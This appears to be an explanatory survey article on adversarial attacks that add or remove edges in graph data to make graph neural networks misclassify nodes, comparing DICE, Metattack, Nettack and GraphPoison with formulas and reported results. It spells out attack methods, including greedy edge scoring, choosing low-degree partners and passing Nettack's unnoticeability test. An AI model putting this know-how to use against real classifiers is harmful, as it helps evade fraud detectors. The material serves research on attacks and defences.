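# Edge removal and edge addition in adversarial attacks on graph data: DICE, Metattack, GraphPoison and how they compare

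## Graphs, node classifiers and what an attacker can change

A structural attack on graph data is a small, deliberate change to the connections in a network that makes a machine-learning model misclassify the network's members. The network might consist of scientific papers that cite one another, bank customers who send each other money, or products that shoppers buy together. Models that sort such items into classes use the connections as well as the items themselves, because connected items are often alike. A genetics paper, for example, mostly cites other genetics papers. An attacker can therefore lower a model's accuracy by adding or deleting a few connections, without changing any of the items. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring system, where fraudsters can evade a fraud detector by faking links to customers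 with high credit.

Research on adversarial attacks against graph neural networks grew quickly from 2018. Nettack, an early method, targets one chosen node at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which lowers accuracy across a whole graph by corrupting the data before training, and compared it with DICE, a simple baseline that makes random edits guided by class labels. All of these methods can both add and remove connections, so differences in their results may reflect how well they search or which kind of edit they make. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, allowed DICE, Metattack and an attack they call GraphPoison only to remove connections. This separates which method finds the best connections to remove from whether adding or removing does more damage.

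### Papers, citations and labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. The standard example in this field is Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific publications in seven research areas. Each publication is a node, and each of the 5,429 edges is a citation between two publications. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treats the edges as undirected, ignoring which paper cites which, and Zügner and Günnemann do the same. Nodes also have features. For a Cora paper, these are 1,433 numbers that record which words from a fixed vocabulary the paper uses.

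The usual way to write down the edges is an adjacency matrix, $A$: a square table with one row and one column per node, which has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they do not. Take three papers, with a link between papers 1 and 2, a link between papers 2 and 3, and no link between papers 1 and 3. Their adjacency matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

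Links have no direction, so the table is symmetric across its diagonal. Each row sums to the node's degree, or number of edges. Paper 2 has degree 2, and the average Cora paper has degree of about 4.

Node classification is the task of predicting a class for every node of a graph when only a few nodes have known labels. In the standard split of Cora, a model is trained on 20 labeled papers per class, 140 in all, and tested for accuracy on 1,000 others. The training data also includes the words and links of all papers, but not the labels of the test papers. This setup is called transductive learning, and it means that changing an edge next to a test paper also changes the training data.

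### How a graph convolutional network uses the edges

Most of the attacks in this literature aim at the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling proposed. A GCN is a neural network that works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every node, the node's representation, and computes a new one:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(S\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad S = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I.$$

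Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations of all nodes at layer $l$, one per row, and $H^{(0)}$ is simply the feature matrix $X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node a link to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees after that addition. The usual model has two layers and ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into class probabilities:

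$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(S\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(S X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

The edges enter only through $S$, so $S$ is where an attacker's edits take effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, write out what a multiplication by $S$ does to a single node $i$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\,h_i + \sum_{j} \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\,h_j,$$

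where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ and $a_{ij}$ is the entry of $A$ for nodes $i$ and $j$. The new representation is a weighted mix of the node's own numbers and those of its neighbours. After two layers the mix also contains the neighbours' neighbours. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a paper without touching its words or its own citations, as Zügner and Günnemann point out.

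The mixing helps a lot on clean data. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN classified 79.8% of the test nodes correctly, while a two-layer network that did not use the edges reached 55.9%. The 24-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the edges contribute, and of how much accuracy a model could lose when they become unreliable.

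The square root in the formula is the degree normalisation, and it means that adding or removing one link also changes the weights of others. Suppose a paper has two links, one of them to a neighbour with three links. The paper's own words get a weight of 1/3, and that neighbour's words get $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 4} \approx 0.29$. If the attacker deletes the paper's other link, its own weight rises to 1/2 and the remaining neighbour's weight to $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4} \approx 0.35$. If the attacker adds a third link instead, the own weight falls to 1/4 and the same neighbour's weight to 0.25. Chen and colleagues likewise explain that removing a link stops messages from passing along it and increases the weight of the links next to it. With two layers, the change reaches every node within two steps of either end of the edited link.

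An edit matters less at high-degree nodes, because one link among fifty changes the mix of neighbours very little. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, report that high-degree nodes are typically harder to attack, and Chen and colleagues found that edges between high-degree nodes have less influence on the trained model.

Many attackers do not work with the GCN itself. They use simple graph convolution (SGC), which Wu and colleagues obtained by deleting the nonlinear function between the layers. Without it, the multiplications by $S$ come together and so do the weight matrices. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) sets out the steps for two layers:

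$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(S\,S X W^{(0)} W^{(1)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(S^2 X W\right).$$

For $K$ layers the formula is $\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}(S^K X \Theta)$, with one weight matrix $\Theta$. $S^K X$ contains nothing to learn, so a program can compute it once and then fit a logistic regression to the result. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The simplification loses little accuracy. Chen and colleagues list accuracies of 81.4% for GCN and 81.0% for SGC on Cora, and 79.0% and 78.9% on Pubmed, a larger citation graph. On Citeseer, a third citation graph, SGC is ahead, with 71.9% against GCN's 70.1%.

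### Homophily

Mixing a node's features with its neighbours' helps when the neighbours resemble it. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, and one measure of it is the share of edges whose two ends have the same label. Citation graphs are highly homophilic. In a heterophilic graph, most edges join nodes of different classes, and averaging over neighbours can blur the differences a classifier needs. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveyed twelve fields and concluded that, in almost all of them, heterophily weakens models that average over neighbours.

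Homophily helps an attacker choose which edges to change. On a graph like Cora, adding an edge between papers on unrelated topics gives the classifier misleading words about both, and removing an edge between papers on the same topic takes away helpful ones. Added edges tend to do more harm. Homophily is a far less reliable guide on heterophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues test on three homophilous graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and two heterophilic ones (Squirrel and Chameleon).

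### Flips, budgets and the number of candidates

An edge flip is one change to the graph: the attacker either adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. The budget, $\Delta$, is the number of flips an attacker may make, and papers usually state it as a percentage of the original edges. With $\hat{A}$ for the adjacency matrix after the attack, the constraint reads

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{A} - A \rVert_0 \le \Delta,$$

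where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that differ. The factor of one half is there because each flip in an undirected graph changes two entries of the matrix. Moving an edge from one place to another uses up two flips. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), inserting or deleting an edge likewise counts as one change, and modifying an edge counts as two.

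Cora's 2,708 nodes form $2{,}708 \times 2{,}707 / 2 = 3{,}665{,}278$ pairs, each of which an attacker could flip. The attacker could remove the edge from 5,429 of these pairs and add one to the other 3,659,849, about 674 times as many. This imbalance grows with the size of the graph, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of nodes while the number of edges rises much more slowly. A budget of 5% of the edges allows 271 flips.

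| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Possible pairs | Additions per removal | Flips at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 3,665,278 | 674 | 271 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 5,532,801 | 1,168 | 236 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 194,370,186 | 4,383 | 2,216 |

An attacker who can only remove edges has fairly few to choose from. On Cora, one could even retrain the model 5,429 times, once without each edge, and rank the edges by how much damage each removal does. Doing the same for each possible addition would take more than three and a half million runs. If the attacker makes 271 flips instead of one, the number of possible combinations has 1,236 digits when any node pair can be flipped and 466 digits when edges can only be removed. No attack tries every combination, so each one relies on some kind of shortcut.

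These counts apply to the complete datasets. Many papers use only the largest connected component, the biggest group of nodes in which a chain of edges leads from any node to any other. Citeseer loses more than a third of its nodes when reduced to this component. Zügner and Günnemann's version has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges, which lowers the ratio of possible additions to possible removals from 1,168 to about 591. Pubmed keeps all its nodes. Jin and colleagues use a version of Cora with 5,069 edges, where a 5% budget allows 253 flips. The Cora-ML graph in Zügner and Günnemann's experiments is a different citation graph from Cora, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. The same percentage budget may therefore allow different numbers of flips in two papers.

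Attackers often face more constraints than a cap on the number of flips. Zügner and Günnemann also forbid any edit that leaves a node with no edges, and they allow only marginal changes to the degree distribution, so that someone who inspects the graph would not notice the tampering. The ban on isolated nodes means an attacker cannot remove a paper's last remaining link.

### What the attacker wants and knows

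A threat model describes an attacker's aims, knowledge and powers. The main distinction in aims is between targeted attacks, where the attacker tries to change the prediction for one chosen node or a small set of nodes, and untargeted attacks, where the attacker tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set.

Writers class attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box according to what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its trained weights. A gray-box attacker typically has the data but not the model, so they train a stand-in, the surrogate, on the same data. They choose flips that harm the surrogate and count on them to harm the real model, the victim, too. A black-box attacker knows the model only through its outputs, or not at all. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) defend the gray-box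 assumption by pointing to citation networks, where anyone can look up links, contents and topics on Google Scholar, but the company that owns the classifier keeps it secret.

Papers use the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box differently. Jin and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker has no training labels, so they class attacks through a surrogate model as gray-box. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) classes gradient attacks through a surrogate as black-box. Jin and colleagues call DICE white-box, although it doesn't use a model. It does use the true class of every node, including test nodes, which Zügner and Günnemann note is more information than any of the methods they compared it with receives. When judging whether a comparison is fair, it is therefore safer to check exactly which data the attacker had than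 to rely on these terms.

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* argues that editing an existing graph requires permission and that large-scale edits can set off alarms. These obstacles are probably greater for removing edges than for adding them. A spammer can easily create fake followers, but deleting a link between two other users requires access to an account or to the database.

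### The attacker's problem

An attacker can strike after the model's training or before it. In an evasion attack, the model has finished training on the clean graph and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes predictions. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, and let $\Phi(A)$ be the set of all graphs that the attacker can reach within the budget and the other constraints. The problem is then

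$$\min_{\hat{A} \in \Phi(A)} \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{A}, X)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A, X)\big).$$

The training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$ measures the model's errors on the labelled nodes. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is usually the model's error on the nodes under attack with a minus sign in front, so that a lower attack loss means more mistakes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, and the model learns from the altered version:

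$$\min_{\hat{A} \in \Phi(A)} \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{A}, X)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{A}, X)\big).$$

The poisoning problem differs from the evasion problem only in the $\hat{A}$ inside the training loss, but this makes it much harder. In evasion $\theta^*$ is fixed, whereas in poisoning each candidate graph has its own $\theta^*$, which the attacker could find exactly only by training a model on that graph. This is called a bilevel problem because one minimisation is nested inside another. Metattack approaches it by computing gradients through the training process.

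The same edge changes can do far more damage through poisoning than through evasion. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to alter 25% of the edges of Cora-ML. Weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the altered one. Weights trained on the altered graph gave only about 50%, even on the clean graph, so almost all the damage came from training on the altered edges. This does not show that evasion is harmless, because Metattack chooses its flips to disrupt training, and an evasion attacker would choose others. The gap is much smaller in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, where Nettack, with one flip per target node, made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of its targets on Cora by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning.

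In both formulas, the attack loss depends on labels that the attacker may not have. An untargeted attacker wants to cause errors on the test nodes, whose labels are hidden. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which uses the same poisoning objective, gives the usual substitutes as the true labels of the training nodes or a model's predictions for the unlabelled nodes.

A removal-only comparison uses the same formulas with one extra condition, $\hat{A}_{uv} \le A_{uv}$ for every pair of nodes, so a 0 in the matrix can never become a 1. An attacker who can both add and remove edges can already produce every graph that satisfies this condition, so a perfect attacker never gains from the restriction and often loses. Real attackers search imperfectly, however, and a method that searches well among removals can do more harm than one that searches badly among both additions and removals.

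The attacks below differ on each of these points. GraphPoison is Chen and colleagues' name for Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on node embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each node's place in the graph. PGD and min-max are two versions of one gradient method. The last row is Chen and colleagues' own removal attack. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if part of its training data were removed.

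| Attack | What the attacker sees | Moment | Target | Permitted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Edges and all true labels; no model | Poisoning | Whole test set | Remove edges within a class, add edges between classes |
| Metattack | Edges, features, training labels; a surrogate | Poisoning | Whole test set | Add and remove |
| GraphPoison | Edges only | Poisoning | Chosen nodes or whole graph | Add and remove |
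| Nettack | Edges, features, training labels; a surrogate | Evasion or poisoning | Chosen node | Add and remove; may also change features |
| PGD, min-max | Everything, including the model | Evasion (PGD), poisoning (min-max) | Whole test set | Add and remove |
| Influence-based removal | Edges, features, training and validation labels; SGC as surrogate | Poisoning | Whole test set | Remove only |

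## One edge added against one edge removed

The most direct way to compare adding with removing is to try every possible single-edge change and count how many predictions each kind can alter. This needs no attack method, so the result does not depend on how well an attack searches. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind the removal-only comparison, ran this experiment on Cora and Citeseer in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a two-layer GCN, froze its weights and took every node in turn as the target. They added each of the target's missing edges and removed each of its existing ones, one at a time, and checked whether the model now put the target in a different class.

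| Graph | Nodes that some addition flips | Nodes that some removal flips | Nodes that either flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% | 79.57% |
| Citeseer | 84.66% | 13.77% | 84.66% |

Adding one well-chosen edge changes the prediction for about four nodes in five, while removing one does so for about one in seven. The last column matches the first, so an addition could flip every node that a removal flipped. Having many neighbours of the right class did not protect a node. One Cora node had 12 links and a two-step neighbourhood entirely of its own class, and a single edge still changed its prediction.

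In the version of Cora used for the table, a typical target has about four edges that can be removed and about 2,480 that can be added. The table therefore compares the best of thousands of additions with the best of about four removals. That is the right comparison for a perfect attacker, but it does not show that a random added edge does more harm than a random removed one. The count also includes nodes that the GCN misclassified before the attack, whose changed predictions might be correct. The result covers only evasion, because the weights stayed frozen, and only edges at the target itself.

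### Why one new neighbour can outweigh several old ones

Chen and colleagues (2021) trace the asymmetry to the averaging inside a GCN. They use the breakdown point from robust statistics, which is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. One corrupted input is enough to do this to an average, so an average with $n$ genuine inputs has a breakdown point of $1/(n+1)$, compared with one half for a median. Removing inputs cannot push an average arbitrarily far, because the average of the remaining inputs still lies between the smallest and largest of the original ones.

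This is an idealisation, since no real paper has infinite word counts, but it has some experimental support. The team replaced the weighted average in a GCN with a median and attacked both models with Nettack, allowing one to five edits per target. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy at each budget by the number of edits allowed and summing the results, for a maximum of 15. On Cora the ordinary GCN scored 2.05 and the median version scored 4.59, which is an improvement but still far below the maximum.

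Nettack's own surrogate gives a more exact account. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, replaced the GCN with the linear two-layer model $S^2XW$. Let $Q = XW$, so that $Q_{uc}$ is the support that node $u$'s own features give to class $c$. The lead that a target $v_0$'s current class $c_{\text{old}}$ has over a rival class $c$ is then a plain sum:

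$$m = \sum_{u} [S^2]_{v_0u}\,\big(Q_{u c_{\text{old}}} - Q_{u c}\big).$$

Every node within two steps of the target contributes one term to the sum. The weights $[S^2]_{v_0u}$ are never negative, so the sign of a term depends only on $u$'s features. Removing an edge deletes or shrinks existing terms, most of which are positive on a homophilic graph. Adding an edge brings in a new term, and the attacker can connect the target to any node in the graph, including any whose features point strongly towards the rival class.

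The weight of the new term depends on the new neighbour's degree. Suppose a target gains its fourth link. If the new neighbour had one link before, its features enter the first layer at a weight of $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 3} \approx 0.26$. If it had 49 links, the weight is $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 51} \approx 0.06$. Attackers should therefore prefer partners with few links. *GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counted how often three gradient-based attacks linked each node to a target. The 50 most popular partners accounted for almost 90% of the choices on Cora and about 80% on Pubmed, and most of them had one or two links. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports the same preference, and adds that the model usually classifies these partners with high confidence.

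### Nettack step by step

In a direct attack the attacker may change the target's own edges and features. In an influencer attack they may change only those of a few other nodes. The attacker first trains the linear surrogate on the clean graph and keeps its weights $W$ fixed from then on. The quantity to increase is the target's margin of misclassification:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(A) = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} [S^2XW]_{v_0c} - [S^2XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}.$$

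Once this number is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target. The formula leaves out the softmax because it shifts all of a node's log-probabilities by the same amount, and that shift cancels in the difference.

The score of a candidate edge $e$ is the loss after flipping it, $s(e) = \mathcal{L}_s(A \pm e)$. Nettack scores every permitted flip, finds the best permitted feature change in the same way (such as adding a word to a paper), and makes whichever change scores higher. It repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. Because this greedy search picks the best change one step at a time, the final set of changes may not be the best set. Nettack does not model the retraining that follows in a poisoning attack and relies on the damage carrying over to the retrained model.

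The search is fast because one flip changes very little of $S^2$. With $\tilde d_u = d_u + 1$, the entry for two different nodes is

$$[S^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\left(\frac{a_{uv}}{\tilde d_u} + \frac{a_{uv}}{\tilde d_v} + \sum_k \frac{a_{uk}a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the common neighbours of $u$ and $v$. Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only their two degrees and one entry of the adjacency matrix, so the program corrects a handful of terms instead of multiplying matrices again. It gets the exact change in the surrogate's loss. Zügner and colleagues compared these exact changes with the gradient, which many other attacks follow, and found that the gradient often approximated them badly and sometimes had the wrong sign.

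A flip must also pass a test meant to keep the attack unnoticeable. The degrees in many real networks roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$. Nettack estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least some minimum $d_{\min}$:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_i \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the degrees of both pooled together. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of each set of degrees under its own exponent, the test statistic is

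$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{altered}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\big],$$

and Nettack allows a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This is very strict. Two sets of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would exceed the limit 95% of the time. An attacker can meet it because the altered graph is almost a copy of the original. A similar rule for features blocks words that do not normally occur alongside a paper's existing words. The attacks succeeded with these rules in place, and without them the degree distribution drifted further and further from the original.

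Nettack's running time is of order $\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N \cdot t + D)$, where $\Delta$ is the budget, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of nodes the attacker controls, $N$ the number of nodes, $t$ the size of the target's two-step neighbourhood and $D$ the number of features. In the Nettack experiments, the budget is the target's degree plus two. A direct attack on a Cora-ML paper with four links therefore takes six rounds of at most 2,809 edge scores each, fewer than 17,000 in all. Scoring every set of six edges at that paper would take about $7 \times 10^{17}$ evaluations.

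Zügner and colleagues' attack was very effective. For each random split of the data, they picked 40 nodes that the surrogate model classified correctly, poisoned the graph for each one and retrained a GCN.

| Share of targets classified correctly | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random added edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer attack | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
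| Nettack, direct attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Polblogs is a network of political blogs. Even random additions did serious damage, provided they joined the target to other classes.

Nettack scores additions and removals on the same scale, so its choices are evidence of which does more damage. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, allowed it one edge flip per target. Of the flips that worked, 99.33% were additions on Cora, and all were additions on Pubmed and Citeseer. The share of additions falls with a larger budget. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, allowed Nettack five flips per target. It made an average of 3.86 additions and 1.14 removals on Cora, and 3.01 additions and 1.99 removals on a graph of loan applicants. One likely reason is that once a target has a few misleading neighbours, removing a helpful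 one gives them more weight under degree normalisation.

### When additions must beat removals

Zhang and colleagues turn the summed-contribution argument into two propositions. They assume that a node $v$ keeps its class exactly as long as a score is positive, and that the score is a sum:

$$s(v) = b_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} w_{vu}\, r_u, \qquad w_{vu} \ge 0.$$

Here $b_v$ comes from the node's own features, and $r_u$ is neighbour $u$'s support for the current class. All current neighbours are assumed to belong to that class, so every $r_u$ is at least zero. The weights are also assumed not to depend on the number of neighbours.

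The first proposition is that if $b_v + \min_u w_{vu} r_u > 0$, no set of removals that leaves at least one neighbour can change the class. In the worst case only the weakest neighbour remains, and the score is still positive. The second proposition is about nodes outside the class that each lower the score by at least $\gamma > 0$ when the attacker links them to $v$. If there are at least $\lceil s(v)/\gamma \rceil$ such nodes, that many additions are enough to change the class. If this number is smaller than the number of neighbours, additions can succeed with a budget at which removals cannot.

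In this example, a node has three neighbours that contribute +0.5 each, and an attacker can find outsiders that contribute −1.2 each. The table gives the node's score when its own features contribute +0.5 and when they contribute −0.2.

| Edit | Own contribution +0.5 | Own contribution −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Remove one neighbour | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Remove two neighbours | 1.0 | 0.3 |
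| Remove all three | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Add one outsider | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Add two outsiders | −0.4 | −1.1 |

Removing edges cannot flip the first node's prediction, because its own features support the right class, but adding two edges does. The second node depends on its neighbours, so removing all three flips its prediction. This is consistent with the first proposition, which covers only attacks that leave at least one neighbour. Many attacks cannot remove all three, because they forbid edits that leave a node with no edges.

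Whether addition or removal needs fewer edge changes depends largely on how negative the available outsiders' contributions are. If the strongest outsider contributed only −0.3, flipping the second node would take five additions but still only three removals. The enumeration on Cora and Citeseer suggests that citation graphs nearly always contain outsiders with much more negative contributions.

A real GCN breaks the assumption that weights do not depend on the number of neighbours. For one layer, multiplying the formula for a node's new representation by $\sqrt{d_v+1}$, which does not change any sign, gives

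$$\sqrt{d_v+1}\;\bar h_v = \frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_v+1}} + \sum_{u}\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u+1}}.$$

Every removal at $v$ lowers $d_v$ and so raises the weight of the node's own features relative to its neighbours'. Removal therefore does more damage than the simple sum predicts if those features point to the wrong class, and less if they point to the right one. Contributions also interact in a nonlinear model. *EvA* (2025), which attacks with a genetic algorithm, shows that flipping several edges together can have a different effect from flipping each one separately, sometimes even the opposite. The propositions help explain the usual pattern but guarantee nothing about a particular GCN.

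The experimental support in *ATEX-CF* is mixed. CF-GNNExplainer, a tool that searches for a small set of removals that changes a prediction, found one for only 54 of 280 correctly classified Cora nodes. But a failed search does not prove that no such set exists, and in another Cora experiment in the same paper the tool changed the prediction for 49% of its targets with an average of 1.70 removals. Zhang and colleagues also ran a more informative test that holds the search method fixed. They took their own method, which normally uses both kinds of edit, and gradually raised the share of the budget that each addition used. When an addition used as much of the budget as a removal, the method flipped 69% of targets. When one addition exceeded the whole budget of five, so that only removals remained, it flipped 43%. Additions clearly helped, but by much less than the gap between 80% and 14% in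 the enumeration, since an attacker who can make several removals recovers part of the difference.

### Does removal stop at a features-only classifier?

Li and colleagues give another reason to worry less about removals. They argue that removing every edge at the target would at worst reduce the GCN to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a node's features, and that an MLP is only slightly less accurate. They do not test this claim, but it is one of their reasons for designing a defence that looks only for added edges. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) also concentrate on added edges in *EDoG*. They point out that authors can cite whomever they like but cannot delete other people's citations of their work, and they report that additions succeed more often.

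This is exactly true only when an attacker deletes all the edges before training. $S$ then becomes the identity matrix and the two-layer GCN becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{ReLU}(XW^{(0)})W^{(1)})$, which is an MLP. Even then the loss can be large. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, the network without edges trailed the GCN by 24 points. In an evasion attack, the model also applies weights it learned from averaged features to the isolated node's raw features. The calculation has the form of an MLP, but it could do worse than an MLP trained on raw features.

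An attacker can also do more harm by removing some of a node's edges than by removing all of them. Suppose a node's own features contribute +0.2, two neighbours contribute +0.5 each, and a third, from another class, contributes −0.4. The total is +0.8. Removing all three edges leaves +0.2, and the node keeps its correct class. Removing only the edges to the first two neighbours leaves −0.2, and the node is misclassified. Removing every edge, which reduces the model to an MLP, is therefore not the worst case for a node that already has misleading neighbours. Such nodes are common in Cora, where about a fifth of the edges join different classes.

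The same applies to poisoning, where the model would learn from a graph with a larger share of misleading edges. With a small budget, though, an attacker can change that share only a little. Zhu and colleagues report that 80.4% of the edges in the 5,069-edge version of Cora connect nodes of the same class. Removing 253 same-class edges, 5% of the total, raises the share of cross-class edges only from 19.6% to 20.6%, while adding 253 cross-class edges raises it to 23.4%.

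The MLP argument is weakest where features carry little information. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on two artificial graphs, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, where nodes have no features and a node's class depends on its place in a pattern of links, so a features-only classifier has nothing to work with. On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer, a removal-only tool, changed the predicted class of 73% of targets with 1.45 removals on average, while Nettack changed 64% with five edge changes, most of them additions. On Tree-Cycles, a method that relied almost entirely on removals changed 74%, against Nettack's 58%. Nettack may be at a disadvantage on these graphs because its surrogate works from features, but the results still show that additions are not always more effective than removals.

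Adding edges can push a GCN's accuracy far below that of a model that uses only node features. Zhu and colleagues used Nettack to poison the edges of 60 randomly chosen targets at a time, allowing as many flips for each target as it had links. The GCN's accuracy on these targets fell from 82.78% to 18.33% on Cora and from 72.78% to 20.56% on Citeseer. On Citeseer, an MLP, which doesn't use edges, beat every graph neural network tested, including models built to resist attacks, the best of which reached 67.78%.

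### Heterophilic graphs

The explanation so far assumes that neighbours mostly share a class. Zhu and colleagues analysed what changes when they do not. They studied evasion attacks on a two-layer linear network, where each node's features are a class signal plus noise and every node has the same share $h$ of same-class neighbours. They proved that on homophilic graphs a single edit raises the attacker's loss only if it increases heterophily, by removing a same-class edge or adding a cross-class one. They also proved that edits at the target node have a larger effect than edits further away.

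On heterophilic graphs the answer depends on degrees. Let $d$ be the target's degree, $d_a$ the degree of the node at the other end of the edit, and $k$ the number of classes. If either node has few links, cross-class additions and same-class removals are still the harmful edits. The rule reverses if $d > k-2$,

$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(k-1)}{d-k+2},$$

and $h$ is small enough. Then only the opposite edits hurt: adding a same-class edge or removing a cross-class one. With five classes and a target with ten links, the other node needs at least seven links. If it has 20, the reversal also requires that fewer than about 8% of links join nodes of the same class. Roughly speaking, a well-connected node in such a graph has a recognisable mix of neighbours from other classes, and a link to its own class disturbs that mix.

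This exception changes which classes an attacker should connect, but it does not make removal the better edit. On the two less homophilic graphs in their tests, a Facebook network and a patent citation network, every successful one-flip attack by Nettack was an addition. The nodes it linked to the targets nearly always had one or two links and never more than five, so the attacks stayed in the low-degree case where cross-class edges are harmful. Only 50% and 64.71% of the added edges joined different classes according to the true labels, but all of them did according to the GCN's predictions. An attacker who goes by the true labels could therefore miss many of the most damaging edges on such graphs. On Chameleon, a heterophilic graph that Zhang and colleagues used, Nettack averaged 4.73 additions and 0.27 removals with five flips per target.

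*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports, from estimates over many edges, that adding a same-class edge helps a GCN more than adding a cross-class edge, on both homophilic and heterophilic graphs. For removals the order reverses, and removing a cross-class edge tends to help more than removing a same-class edge. Most edges in a heterophilic graph are cross-class, so an attacker who can only remove edges has few good options there.

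### Changing the mix of additions and removals

The experiments above attack one node at a time. Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, varied the ratio of added to removed edges, $\gamma$, in an untargeted evasion attack. They assumed full access to the trained model and used GNNExplainer to find the edges most responsible for each prediction. Among the nodes at the ends of these edges, they added random edges between classes and removed random edges within classes.

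For a GCN on Cora, the error rate rose from 18.8% on the clean graph to 35.5% when additions outnumbered removals, and to 30.4% when removals outnumbered additions. On Citeseer it rose from 28.3% to 51.7% with mostly additions and 39.6% with mostly removals. The gap was widest on Pubmed, where the error rate of GraphSAGE, another graph neural network, rose from 22.7% to 44.8% with mostly additions and 23.8% with mostly removals. Raising the share of removals further also increased the error rate, but more slowly than raising the share of additions.

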